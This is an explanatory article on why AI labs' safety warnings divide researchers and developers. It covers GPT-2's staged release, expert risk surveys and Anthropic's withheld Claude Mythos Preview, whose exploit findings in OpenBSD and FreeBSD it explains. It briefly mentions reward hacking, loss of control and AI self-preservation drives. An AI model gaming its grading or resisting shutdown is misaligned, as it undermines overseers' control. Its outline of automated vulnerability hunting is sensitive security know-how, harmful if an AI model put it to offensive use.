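# Why AI labs' safety warnings divide technical communities, and what makes such warnings credible

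## What are AI labs warning about, and who doubts them?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell access to their models while also warning the public that the models are dangerous or soon will be. Technical people disagree sharply about these warnings. Some treat them as testimony from the people best placed to know. Others see them as advertising, because describing a product as too powerful to sell makes it sound impressive. Still others suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules to serve their own interests.

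"Frontier" has no single definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies it to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Unlike the first definition, this threshold does not change as the best systems improve.

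### What a lab publishes and what it keeps

A capability-risk disclosure is a lab's public statement that a model can do something dangerous, along with any evidence the lab gives. Most of the detail is in system cards, the reports on tests and risks that labs publish with their models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of AI documentation, describes OpenAI's card for GPT-5 as covering biological risk, cybersecurity stress tests, tests for deception, and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) by several outside organisations. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 adds, among other things, investigations of reward hacking, where a model games its grading instead of doing the task. Both cards are among the fuller examples. Across 100 model cards, the shorter documents from which system cards grew, the review found technical categories present more than 90% of the time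 and safety-critical ones often less than half the time. A category counts as present if it has a heading, whether the testing under it was good or poor.

A safety framework, which comes earlier in the process, is a lab's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that commits its developer to publishing each model's capabilities, evaluations and risk classification, "with care taken to minimize information hazards" and to protect commercially sensitive information. Both are reasonable grounds for withholding information, but the developer decides when they apply.

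California has made some of this compulsory. According to the bill digest carried by CalMatters, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of certain catastrophic risk assessments. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the bill also protects whistleblowers. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the approach as "very light-touch" and based mainly on transparency.

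The warnings that most people hear come from essays, testimony and speeches. They rely on safety framing, which means presenting a model, a release decision or a policy position mainly in terms of the danger it poses or prevents. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that the heads of both companies were making such warnings in September 2026, in venues ranging from social media to the United Nations.

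Outsiders have trouble checking these warnings because they cannot repeat a test on a model version the lab has not released. The lab also holds the full results and chooses when to speak publicly. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether a lab softened or withheld bad findings. Even when a lab gives assessors access, it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that assess or insure AI companies. This is a conflict of interest, meaning a stake that could bias what a source reports, whether or not it does. The term applies equally to critics, evaluators and labs. System cards leave outsiders with a similar problem. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that readers who know little about a model's training data cannot independently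 verify the producer's claims about the model.

Labs have a good reason for some of their secrecy. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists what outside evaluators could use to confirm a lab's results, including complete internal reports with methods and thresholds, and red-teaming transcripts, but notes that detailed transcripts might reveal hazardous information. For example, a full record of a model helping to design a pathogen would help someone else do the same. Redaction can reduce this problem, but the public evidence is still likely to be thinnest for the most alarming warnings, so those from an honest lab may look much like those from a lab that is bluffing.

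### Four different warnings

People speak of "the labs' warnings" as though there were one. There are at least four, and they rest on different evidence.

The first warning is about cyberattacks. A model may be able to find vulnerabilities, software flaws that an attacker could exploit, and write the code that exploits them. This is the easiest of the four warnings to check, because people outside the lab can verify whether a flaw in public software exists.

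It is harder to verify the warning that a model could give a person with modest training the expertise to make a weapon, such as a biological one. A lab can test how well the model answers specialists' questions or how much it helps novices with harmless tasks. But nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would be to have novices try to make a weapon with the model's help, and few readers of a system card could judge the biology.

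Loss of control means a model acting against the intentions of the people running it, in ways they cannot stop. The evidence for this risk combines odd behaviour in tests, real incidents and extrapolation to stronger models. Researchers who agree on every incident can still disagree about the extrapolation.

The last warning is that AI development, especially once AI does much of the research, is moving faster than safety work or government can follow. It concerns the whole industry more than any one model, and it tends to come with a policy proposal, as in the 2026 calls to slow development.

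An audience can accept one of these warnings and reject another. A security engineer may be certain that models find serious flaws and still regard loss of control as science fiction. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained to the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that talk of existential risk was again pushing aside dangers that exist today, such as military AI. Shoker plainly thinks AI can be dangerous, but she disagrees with the companies about which dangers to talk about.

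### Who can judge what

Machine-learning researchers build and train models, so they can judge whether a result is new, how hard it would be to reproduce and whether the benchmarks are meaningful. Their training teaches them much less about how a disinformation campaign or a weapons laboratory works.

Security engineers know what it takes to turn a flaw into a working attack on a defended system, which is different from finding the flaw. They also have established practices for handling dangerous knowledge, and they notice when a lab uses the vocabulary of those practices without following them.

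Open source maintainers, who are responsible for freely available software projects, decide which reported flaws are real, so they notice changes in AI capability through the reports they receive. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, described AI-written security reports as an obvious joke until early 2026. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes him as saying, "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched." His account is first-hand evidence about the reports, but not about what any unreleased model can do.

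Application developers, who build products on top of the models, probably use them the most and judge them by that experience. On 8 April 2026, hours after Anthropic announced that it would withhold a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, one developer on the forum Hacker News described losing a day to a simple interface bug that leading models from three companies had failed to fix. The developer then fixed it by hand in about 20 minutes, in an unfamiliar programming language. Experience like that makes warnings about dangerous models sound absurd. But the withheld model was not among those that failed, and a model that is good at finding memory errors in an operating system may still be bad at web page layout.

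Many people in all these groups also work with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They are used to testing claims about a model by running it. They can't do this when a lab warns about a model they cannot run, which is partly why the first well-known warning of this kind went badly.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The lab had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. On familiar topics, it could continue a given opening with several paragraphs of coherent prose about half the time. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would release only a version with 117 million parameters. It withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code out of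 concern that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) called the decision the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret for safety reasons.

OpenAI's post about GPT-2 is more hesitant than its reputation suggests. "We are not sure that it is the right decision today," the lab wrote, calling the decision an experiment. It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model and said it hoped to give the field time to talk. The post does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", though headlines used it or something close to it. The Next Web reported OpenAI's explanation that it had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but could not be sure that it wasn't. The article still put much of the blame on OpenAI for combining two topics, a specific model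 and the ethics of releasing models in general, in one embargoed email to reporters.

Researchers quickly objected. In a post carried by Zeus News, machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton described OpenAI's work as good but entirely ordinary, a step that any of dozens of labs might take within a month or two. Lipton had considered fabricated text a real risk since 2015 and found it plausible that OpenAI was worried, but was puzzled by the idea that one lab could achieve anything by withholding what everybody else was about to have.

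In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) estimated that training GPT-2 would cost roughly $50,000 in rented computing, and perhaps double that after trial and error. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times the parameters, so Howard assumed it would need about 80 processors for a month. A foreign government could find $100,000 for a disinformation campaign, but a student or small organisation could not, so withholding the model would shut out many people who might have built defences. But a couple of months' delay gave everybody some warning. Howard wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model. Within days, Axios quoted Howard as saying OpenAI had done the right thing and explained it badly.

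Others objected that outsiders could not check OpenAI's claims. OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model before the announcement, while academics had only the small one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment. It also criticized the lab's use of the phrase "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means telling the vendor about a flaw, waiting for the repair and then publishing. GPT-2 had no vendor to tell and no repair to wait for, and in February OpenAI had set no date for publication. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), granted that people would believe this particular result because of OpenAI's reputation, but observed that the lab had earned that reputation through earlier work that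 outsiders could inspect.

Some also questioned OpenAI's motive. Anima Anandkumar, then research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused the company of using the danger as clickbait. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, was among those who called the affair a publicity stunt.

OpenAI had defenders too. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), Eric Zelikman worried less about perfect fake articles than about endless short comments that make a cause appear to have public support. GPT-2 was already good enough to write those. Zelikman expected a copy to appear online within months whatever OpenAI did, but still thought withholding the full model was worthwhile as practice on a lower-stakes case before harder ones arose.

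Over the next nine months OpenAI replaced its refusal with what it called a staged release, which partly addressed the complaint about access. It published a version with 345 million parameters in May, when it also began sharing larger ones with selected partners, and a version with 774 million in August. By then, OpenAI reported, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Partners at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked some of the samples. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledging that it could not be aware of every threat. Another partner had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

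The November post doesn't prove that the February warning was false. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, nine months of discussion and partial access may have done some good, or misuse may have gone unnoticed, since OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the lab thought too low to rely on alone. The record fits all three explanations, but it best fits a modest version of the first, because rival groups had built similar systems and no wave of abuse followed in that time.

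Critics still bring up the episode. In June 2026 Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, summed it up as "Scare, hype, release" and pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who went on to help found Anthropic, had co-written the 2019 post. The Hacker News thread with the complaint about the interface bug began when a user, surprisetalk, reposted a 2019 article about GPT-2 in the hours after the Mythos news. Some developers there saw GPT-2 as the original false alarm. Others concluded from the amount of machine-written rubbish now online that OpenAI had been right about where the technology was heading. Both groups have a point, because the first is judging GPT-2 itself while the second is judging a class of models, and the 2019 announcement did not clearly distinguish between them.

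### Sincere, right, or checkable

Much of the argument over GPT-2 and later warnings confuses three questions: whether the lab is sincere, whether it is right, and whether an outsider can tell. Sincerity depends on what the lab's people believe, and a commercial motive does not settle it. Lipton thought OpenAI had probably orchestrated the press coverage but might also have been honestly worried. Whether the lab is right depends on what the model can do and what people then do with it, not on the lab's motives. In February 2019, a researcher without access to the full model mostly could not tell. By November, anyone with the hardware could download GPT-2 and find out, but OpenAI was no longer withholding the model, which was the decision the warning was meant to justify.

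## How divided are researchers and software developers over these warnings?

No survey or experiment appears to have shown researchers or developers a frontier lab's warning and asked whether they believed it. Existing studies have instead measured how likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is, what worries them most, which safety arguments they have heard of, and how Reddit users feel about each company's models. These findings are relevant to how people receive the warnings, but someone can fear AI and still distrust the labs, or trust a lab and still think it is mistaken.

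Opinions are polarized, in the strict sense, when they gather in two clusters that move apart over time. Researchers can disagree widely without being polarized, as they would if a thousand of them gave probabilities of disaster spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Commentators often call the technical world polarized over AI risk, but showing this takes a study that measures how answers are distributed and repeats the question later.

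### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

Since 2016, Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at the top AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest survey, which Grace and colleagues ran in 2024 and released in 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or severely and permanently disempower it, and that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Because most respondents were academics, Alexander uses the figures to argue that experts outside the AI companies share the companies' concern.

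The 2023 wave, with 2,778 respondents, produced lower estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who received one version of the extinction question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

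If more than half of the 2024 group answered 10% or higher, their median was at least 10%, which looks like a doubling in a year. The real rise could be smaller, because AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways in 2023, and one version already had a median of 10%. Alexander does not say which version the 2024 figure comes from. The two waves also reached different people, which makes them harder to compare.

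Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined an invitation to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. The question with the 5% median asks only about "future AI advances", without that assumption, so this part of Dietterich's complaint applies more to the rest of the survey.

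His refusal points to a different problem, because the answers will lean towards concern if skeptics tend to read the questions and leave. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly 14% responded. In a more extreme case of self-selection, people who chose to attend a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly adapted version of the same question, about three times the researchers' figure. AI Impacts picks its invitees by publication record, which is much better, but a 14% response rate leaves room for a milder version of the same effect.

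AI Impacts has a decent reply to concerns about wording. According to its *FAQ*, every respondent who finished the 2023 survey answered questions about extinction-like outcomes in two ways. The median was 5% for three of the four wordings and 10% for the other, so one loaded phrase can't have produced the result. But all four wordings asked for the chance of something like extinction, and a respondent who had never thought much about it might well write 5% to mean "probably not, but who knows".

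### What worries researchers most

People give quite different answers when a survey doesn't mention extinction first. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers. The survey ran in June and July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. One open question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3.4% of answers named existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% that named hype.

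O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London present the low figure as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative, long-term risks. They also criticise the 2023 AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge, and note that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Their criticism of the framing is fair, but the two surveys' results are compatible. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry more about fake news because it is already a problem.

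The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Separate categories covered alignment and control (whether AI systems follow human values and stay under human control), with 4.0% of answers, advanced AI, with 2.0%, and human disempowerment, with 1.0%. An answer could fall into as many as three categories, so the four together cover at most 10.4% of answers. At that maximum, fears of powerful AI would be about as common as worries about malicious use. Such fears are common among researchers, but they are far from being most researchers' main worry.

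Despite the low figure for existential risk, researchers share some of the labs' concerns. Warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons are mostly about malicious use, which is researchers' most common worry. When researchers chose from a list of possible harms, cybercrime was among their top three, along with disinformation and the use of data without consent. The UK public had the same top three in an earlier official survey.

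Much of the split between fear and dismissal seems to follow beliefs about where the technology is going. In the survey, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2% named hype, compared with 1% and 10% among those who did not. The survey left AGI undefined, and these are correlations, but they suggest that people's views of a lab's warning may depend heavily on their forecasts about AGI, which the warning does little to change.

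In the survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype as their main worry (7%, against 4%). But "companies" here means any firm, and staff at frontier labs are probably a small part of the group. A majority of respondents agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. This is the closest the survey comes to measuring the labs' credibility, but a researcher could agree with it and still believe a particular warning about hacking.

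The general public is more pessimistic about AI than researchers are. In the UK survey, 28% of people thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers. In the United States, 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported that survey.

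Researchers may have moved in the same direction since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This doesn't necessarily mean that they trust the labs more, since someone could want a slowdown either because the companies' warnings are convincing or because the companies seem unfit to be in charge.

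### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find the beliefs underneath the numbers. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and these six show the groups' average answers:

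| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
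| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers. Safety researchers differed from both groups, most on whether risks are overstated and whether people could simply switch a bad system off. They differed much less on whether an advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself. So the main dispute may be about whether an AI could succeed in resisting its operators, more than whether it would try.

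The safety column is weak evidence. Nine per cent of 111 is about ten people, and the averages are all exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven answered these questions. Most of them came from the Cambridge AI safety fellowship under which Field did the research. The gap is probably real, because people who think the risk is negligible rarely choose to work on it, but its size is unknown.

Among all respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. It would be a mistake to count this group as either believers or deniers.

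Field also asked how familiar respondents were with the ideas. A third had never heard of the AI alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend) or had heard only the name. The figure was 63% for instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (Field's abstract puts awareness of the term at 21%, lower than the detailed results imply.) Only 2% were that unfamiliar with logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

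The least concerned respondents knew the least about these concepts, and Field concludes that better explanation should come first. That may be right, but their lack of concern could also explain their lack of knowledge, since people who find the subject far-fetched have little reason to learn its vocabulary, while those who already worry will seek it out. The safety researchers were less familiar with some of the harder machine-learning concepts, so a skeptic could use the same survey to argue that worry comes from knowing less about machine learning.

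An experiment could separate these explanations. Field's survey included an experiment in which respondents read a randomly chosen passage and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that avoided existential risk. None was a lab's official statement. The experiment compares arguments, whereas a test of the labs' credibility would keep the argument the same and change who appears to be making it.

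The survey answers about whether current methods can lead to AGI are probably out of date. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing methods could produce AGI, and O'Donovan and colleagues describe an AAAI survey of 475 members in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. Models have advanced a great deal since then. If doubts about capability caused much of the skepticism, a survey today might find less of it, or find that people are now skeptical for other reasons.

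### What developers and other users post

There is less evidence about working software developers. Large polls of programmers, such as the annual survey by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, measure trust in what AI tools produce, which is different from trust in safety warnings. Two developers could give the same answer about accuracy and still disagree about the warnings. One who has to check every line a model writes may find talk of dangerous AI ridiculous, while another may conclude that people should be warned about an unreliable system with access to real servers.

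Studies of Reddit have a similar limitation. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 posts from 20 AI forums between October 2022 and December 2025 and compared opinion before and after model releases. They used a language model to label each post as positive, neutral or negative about the AI model it mentioned. Its labels matched those of human readers fairly well, scoring 0.82 out of 1 on a sample of 150 posts. Overall, 38% of posts were negative and 20% were positive.

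Opinion of AI models generally soured, but opinion of Anthropic's improved. From late 2023 to late 2025, the positive share of posts about its models rose from roughly 20% to 35%, and the negative share fell from 49% to 27%. The negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% by late 2025. Around an average Anthropic release, the positive share rose by 3.0 percentage points and the negative share fell by 4.4, while both shares changed by less than a point around an average OpenAI release. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute much of Anthropic's gain to its programming tool, Claude Code, and to how well the models suited that tool.

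So a company that had long talked about the dangers of AI became more popular with these users, and its warnings evidently did not put them off the product. Sentiment about a model can't establish whether they agreed with the warnings, ignored them, or dismissed them and kept coding. The posts also stop before 2026, and many of the people who wrote them don't write software.

### Polarized, or just divided?

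Overall, the evidence fits disagreement better than polarization. If researchers were split into two hostile camps, many would have only hopes or only fears, but AI Impacts found few such people in 2023. Among respondents who thought human-level AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, nearly half still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by how they saw AI's risks and benefits, according to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues. The largest group, at 40.9%, saw high levels of both, while 20.6% were simply positive about AI and only 9.5% were skeptical of it.

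Field's survey is the best evidence for two camps, but it doesn't establish that people fall into separate groups. Field describes one outlook in which AI is a controllable tool and another in which it is an uncontrollable agent. Someone who believes that AIs will have no goals of their own also tends to believe that people can switch them off and that others exaggerate the risks. Field found these patterns by measuring which beliefs go together, and beliefs can go together even when people's views range continuously from one outlook to the other.

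Answers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, of 1.19. It would have been 2 if half the respondents had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, so they were not cleanly split between the extremes. They could still have been split between people who somewhat agree and people who somewhat disagree.

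In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises risk because governments and societies have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of the world's population. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. A lab's evidence about what its model can do would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how well institutions respond.

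It is harder to judge whether the groups are moving apart, because Field asked only once and the AI Impacts survey waves reached different people. Where opinion has moved, it seems to have shifted in one direction rather than split. The AI Impacts medians may have risen between 2023 and 2024. If opinion on Reddit were polarizing, both praise and complaints would replace neutral posts. Neutral posts about OpenAI's models did become scarcer, but complaints replaced them and praise barely changed. Posts about Anthropic's models shifted from complaint towards praise, and the neutral share did not shrink.

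Some online forums seem polarized over AI. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 931,640 Reddit posts and found that 30.0% were toxic in forums that exist to attack, defend or debate AI, compared with 4.4% in general AI forums. In the pro-AI forums, two-thirds of the toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI. Zhang and colleagues picked these forums because they take sides, so the results don't show how common such hostility is among developers. The disputes are also mostly about issues other than safety warnings. Many of the forums are about AI-generated art, and the protest their members discuss most is altering images to spoil them for AI training. Only one of the 21 forums mentions AI's dangers in its name, and it accounts for about 2% of the posts.

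## What happened when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview?

No survey has measured how experts respond to a lab's warning, but they argued in public for months about one that Anthropic issued in April 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available because of how well the model could hack. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model for defensive work, as would more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open source security groups.

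Anthropic argued that defenders needed a head start because AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and other developers would soon have similar models. The company said it wanted to release models of this class eventually, once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs, and would try those safeguards on a weaker model first. Unlike OpenAI's delay with GPT-2, this one gave people something to do in the meantime, because vendors could repair the vulnerabilities.

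The warning reached people outside technical circles. German banks said they were consulting the authorities about the risks, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

### What Anthropic showed on the first day

Most of the evidence was in a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It reported that the model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written many exploits, which are working programs that use a flaw to attack.

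The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, each on a different file. Each copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report if the test succeeded. Another copy then judged whether the reported flaw was real and important. Most of the flaws in the post involved illegal use of memory, which a standard tool can detect automatically, so the model could not easily mistake a false finding for a real one.

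One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When OpenBSD sends data, it keeps a list of the gaps that the receiving machine has not yet acknowledged. An attacker could send an acknowledgement that started about two billion bytes away from the real data. OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting one 32-bit number from another, and at that distance the result overflowed, so OpenBSD treated the position as both before the gap and after the last acknowledged byte. It then deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. Anthropic's thousand runs over OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

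A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, was more serious. FreeBSD's file-sharing server copied up to 400 bytes from a network message into a space with room for 96, which let an attacker overwrite neighbouring memory. Without human help, the model found the flaw and wrote an exploit that would let anyone on the internet take complete control of the server. The attack was too long for one message, so the model split it across six.

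Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, its next-best model. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

Outsiders had to take much of the rest on trust. Over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published hash commitments, which are short codes computed from the hidden documents, so that it could later show it had not altered them. The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws relied heavily on the model's own severity ratings. Human contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them, but Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that they could not be certain about the unreviewed ones. They also reported that several thousand scans of the Linux kernel had produced no working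 remote attack, although the model had found ways for an ordinary user of a Linux machine to gain full control of it.

### Missing counts and a missing sandbox

Some critics were annoyed by the evidence they found in the system card. A security blogger complained in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* that only seven of the card's nearly 250 pages covered security, the subject of all the publicity. That count leaves out the technical post, but the post also gave outsiders few flaws to look up. In April VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, searched the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities (CVEs) and found 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers and only one explicitly attributed to Project Glasswing.

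Anthropic explained the short list by saying it was following responsible disclosure, which often gives developers 90 days for repairs. The list was therefore a good reason to withhold judgment rather than conclude that Anthropic was wrong. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus passed on a complaint from a friend in cybersecurity who accepted some of the results but disliked hearing about a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate.

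The Firefox comparison had a more specific weakness. Carlini and colleagues disclosed in a footnote that the exploits ran against a test program imitating part of Firefox. The program lacked the browser's process sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, and other defences. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport cited Philo Groves, who pointed this out and added that the test built on flaws Opus had already found.

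Both points are correct, so 181 exploits are not 181 ways to take over a Firefox user's computer. But Opus 4.6 faced the same weakened target and almost always failed, so the comparison still shows that Mythos Preview was better at exploiting it. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had separately chained four flaws to escape a browser's sandboxes. That would have answered the objection, but the flaws were still unrepaired and the company gave no details.

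### Could small models do the same?

If cheap models that anyone can download find the same flaws, withholding Mythos Preview protects nobody. Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, set out to test whether they do. AISLE sells its own AI system for finding flaws, so it had a commercial interest in the result, but it also had a track record of finding them, with 15 CVEs in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL.

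In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested other AI models on the individual functions (named blocks of code) that contained Anthropic's showcase flaws. For the FreeBSD flaw, Fort added some context about where the data came from and prompted eight inexpensive models, most of them open-weight, to look for vulnerabilities. All eight found the flaw, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, but the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b identified the whole chain of errors in a single attempt. Another model, Qwen3 32B, classified the same code as robust.

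Choosing the right function is a large part of the work, though, and Fort had already done it. A large program has thousands of functions, nearly all of them sound. Suppose there are 10,000 and one has a serious flaw. A model that always catches the flaw but wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions will raise about 500 false alarms that somebody has to check. A test that uses only the flawed function can't measure false alarms, so a model that called every piece of code vulnerable would get a perfect score.

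A reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times on each version and added the results on 9 April. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code they reported a flaw that was no longer there. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Repaired code looks a lot like flawed code, so the error rate on ordinary functions is probably lower, but even a much lower rate would overwhelm a maintainer with false reports.

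Fort had said from the start that the tests did not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own. He mainly argued that the system around a model matters more than the model, because the system chooses the code, checks each suspected flaw and filters out mistakes. Fort tested the small models without the kind of system Anthropic used, so they might do better with one. However, none of their answers included splitting the FreeBSD attack over several messages. Some contained other ways around the length limit, which Fort did not test.

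In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), another security vendor, Semgrep, soon tested the search problem directly by giving five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, eight attempts each at the complete files containing the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws. None explained either flaw fully. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 named the right function and part of the mechanism twice, while Opus 4.6 usually reached the function only after blaming something else. When Semgrep supplied the function alone, both models identified it and part of the mechanism in all eight attempts. They did much better when the search was narrowed from one file to one function, but a real search starts with a whole codebase.

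Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview, and its eight attempts per file were few compared with Anthropic's thousand runs over OpenBSD, even if those runs were spread over many files. So the experiment can't show that only Mythos Preview would have succeeded. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Fort's research should not change anyone's estimate of Mythos at all. That goes slightly too far, because Fort showed that Anthropic's most serious public example is easy to recognise once someone knows where to look.

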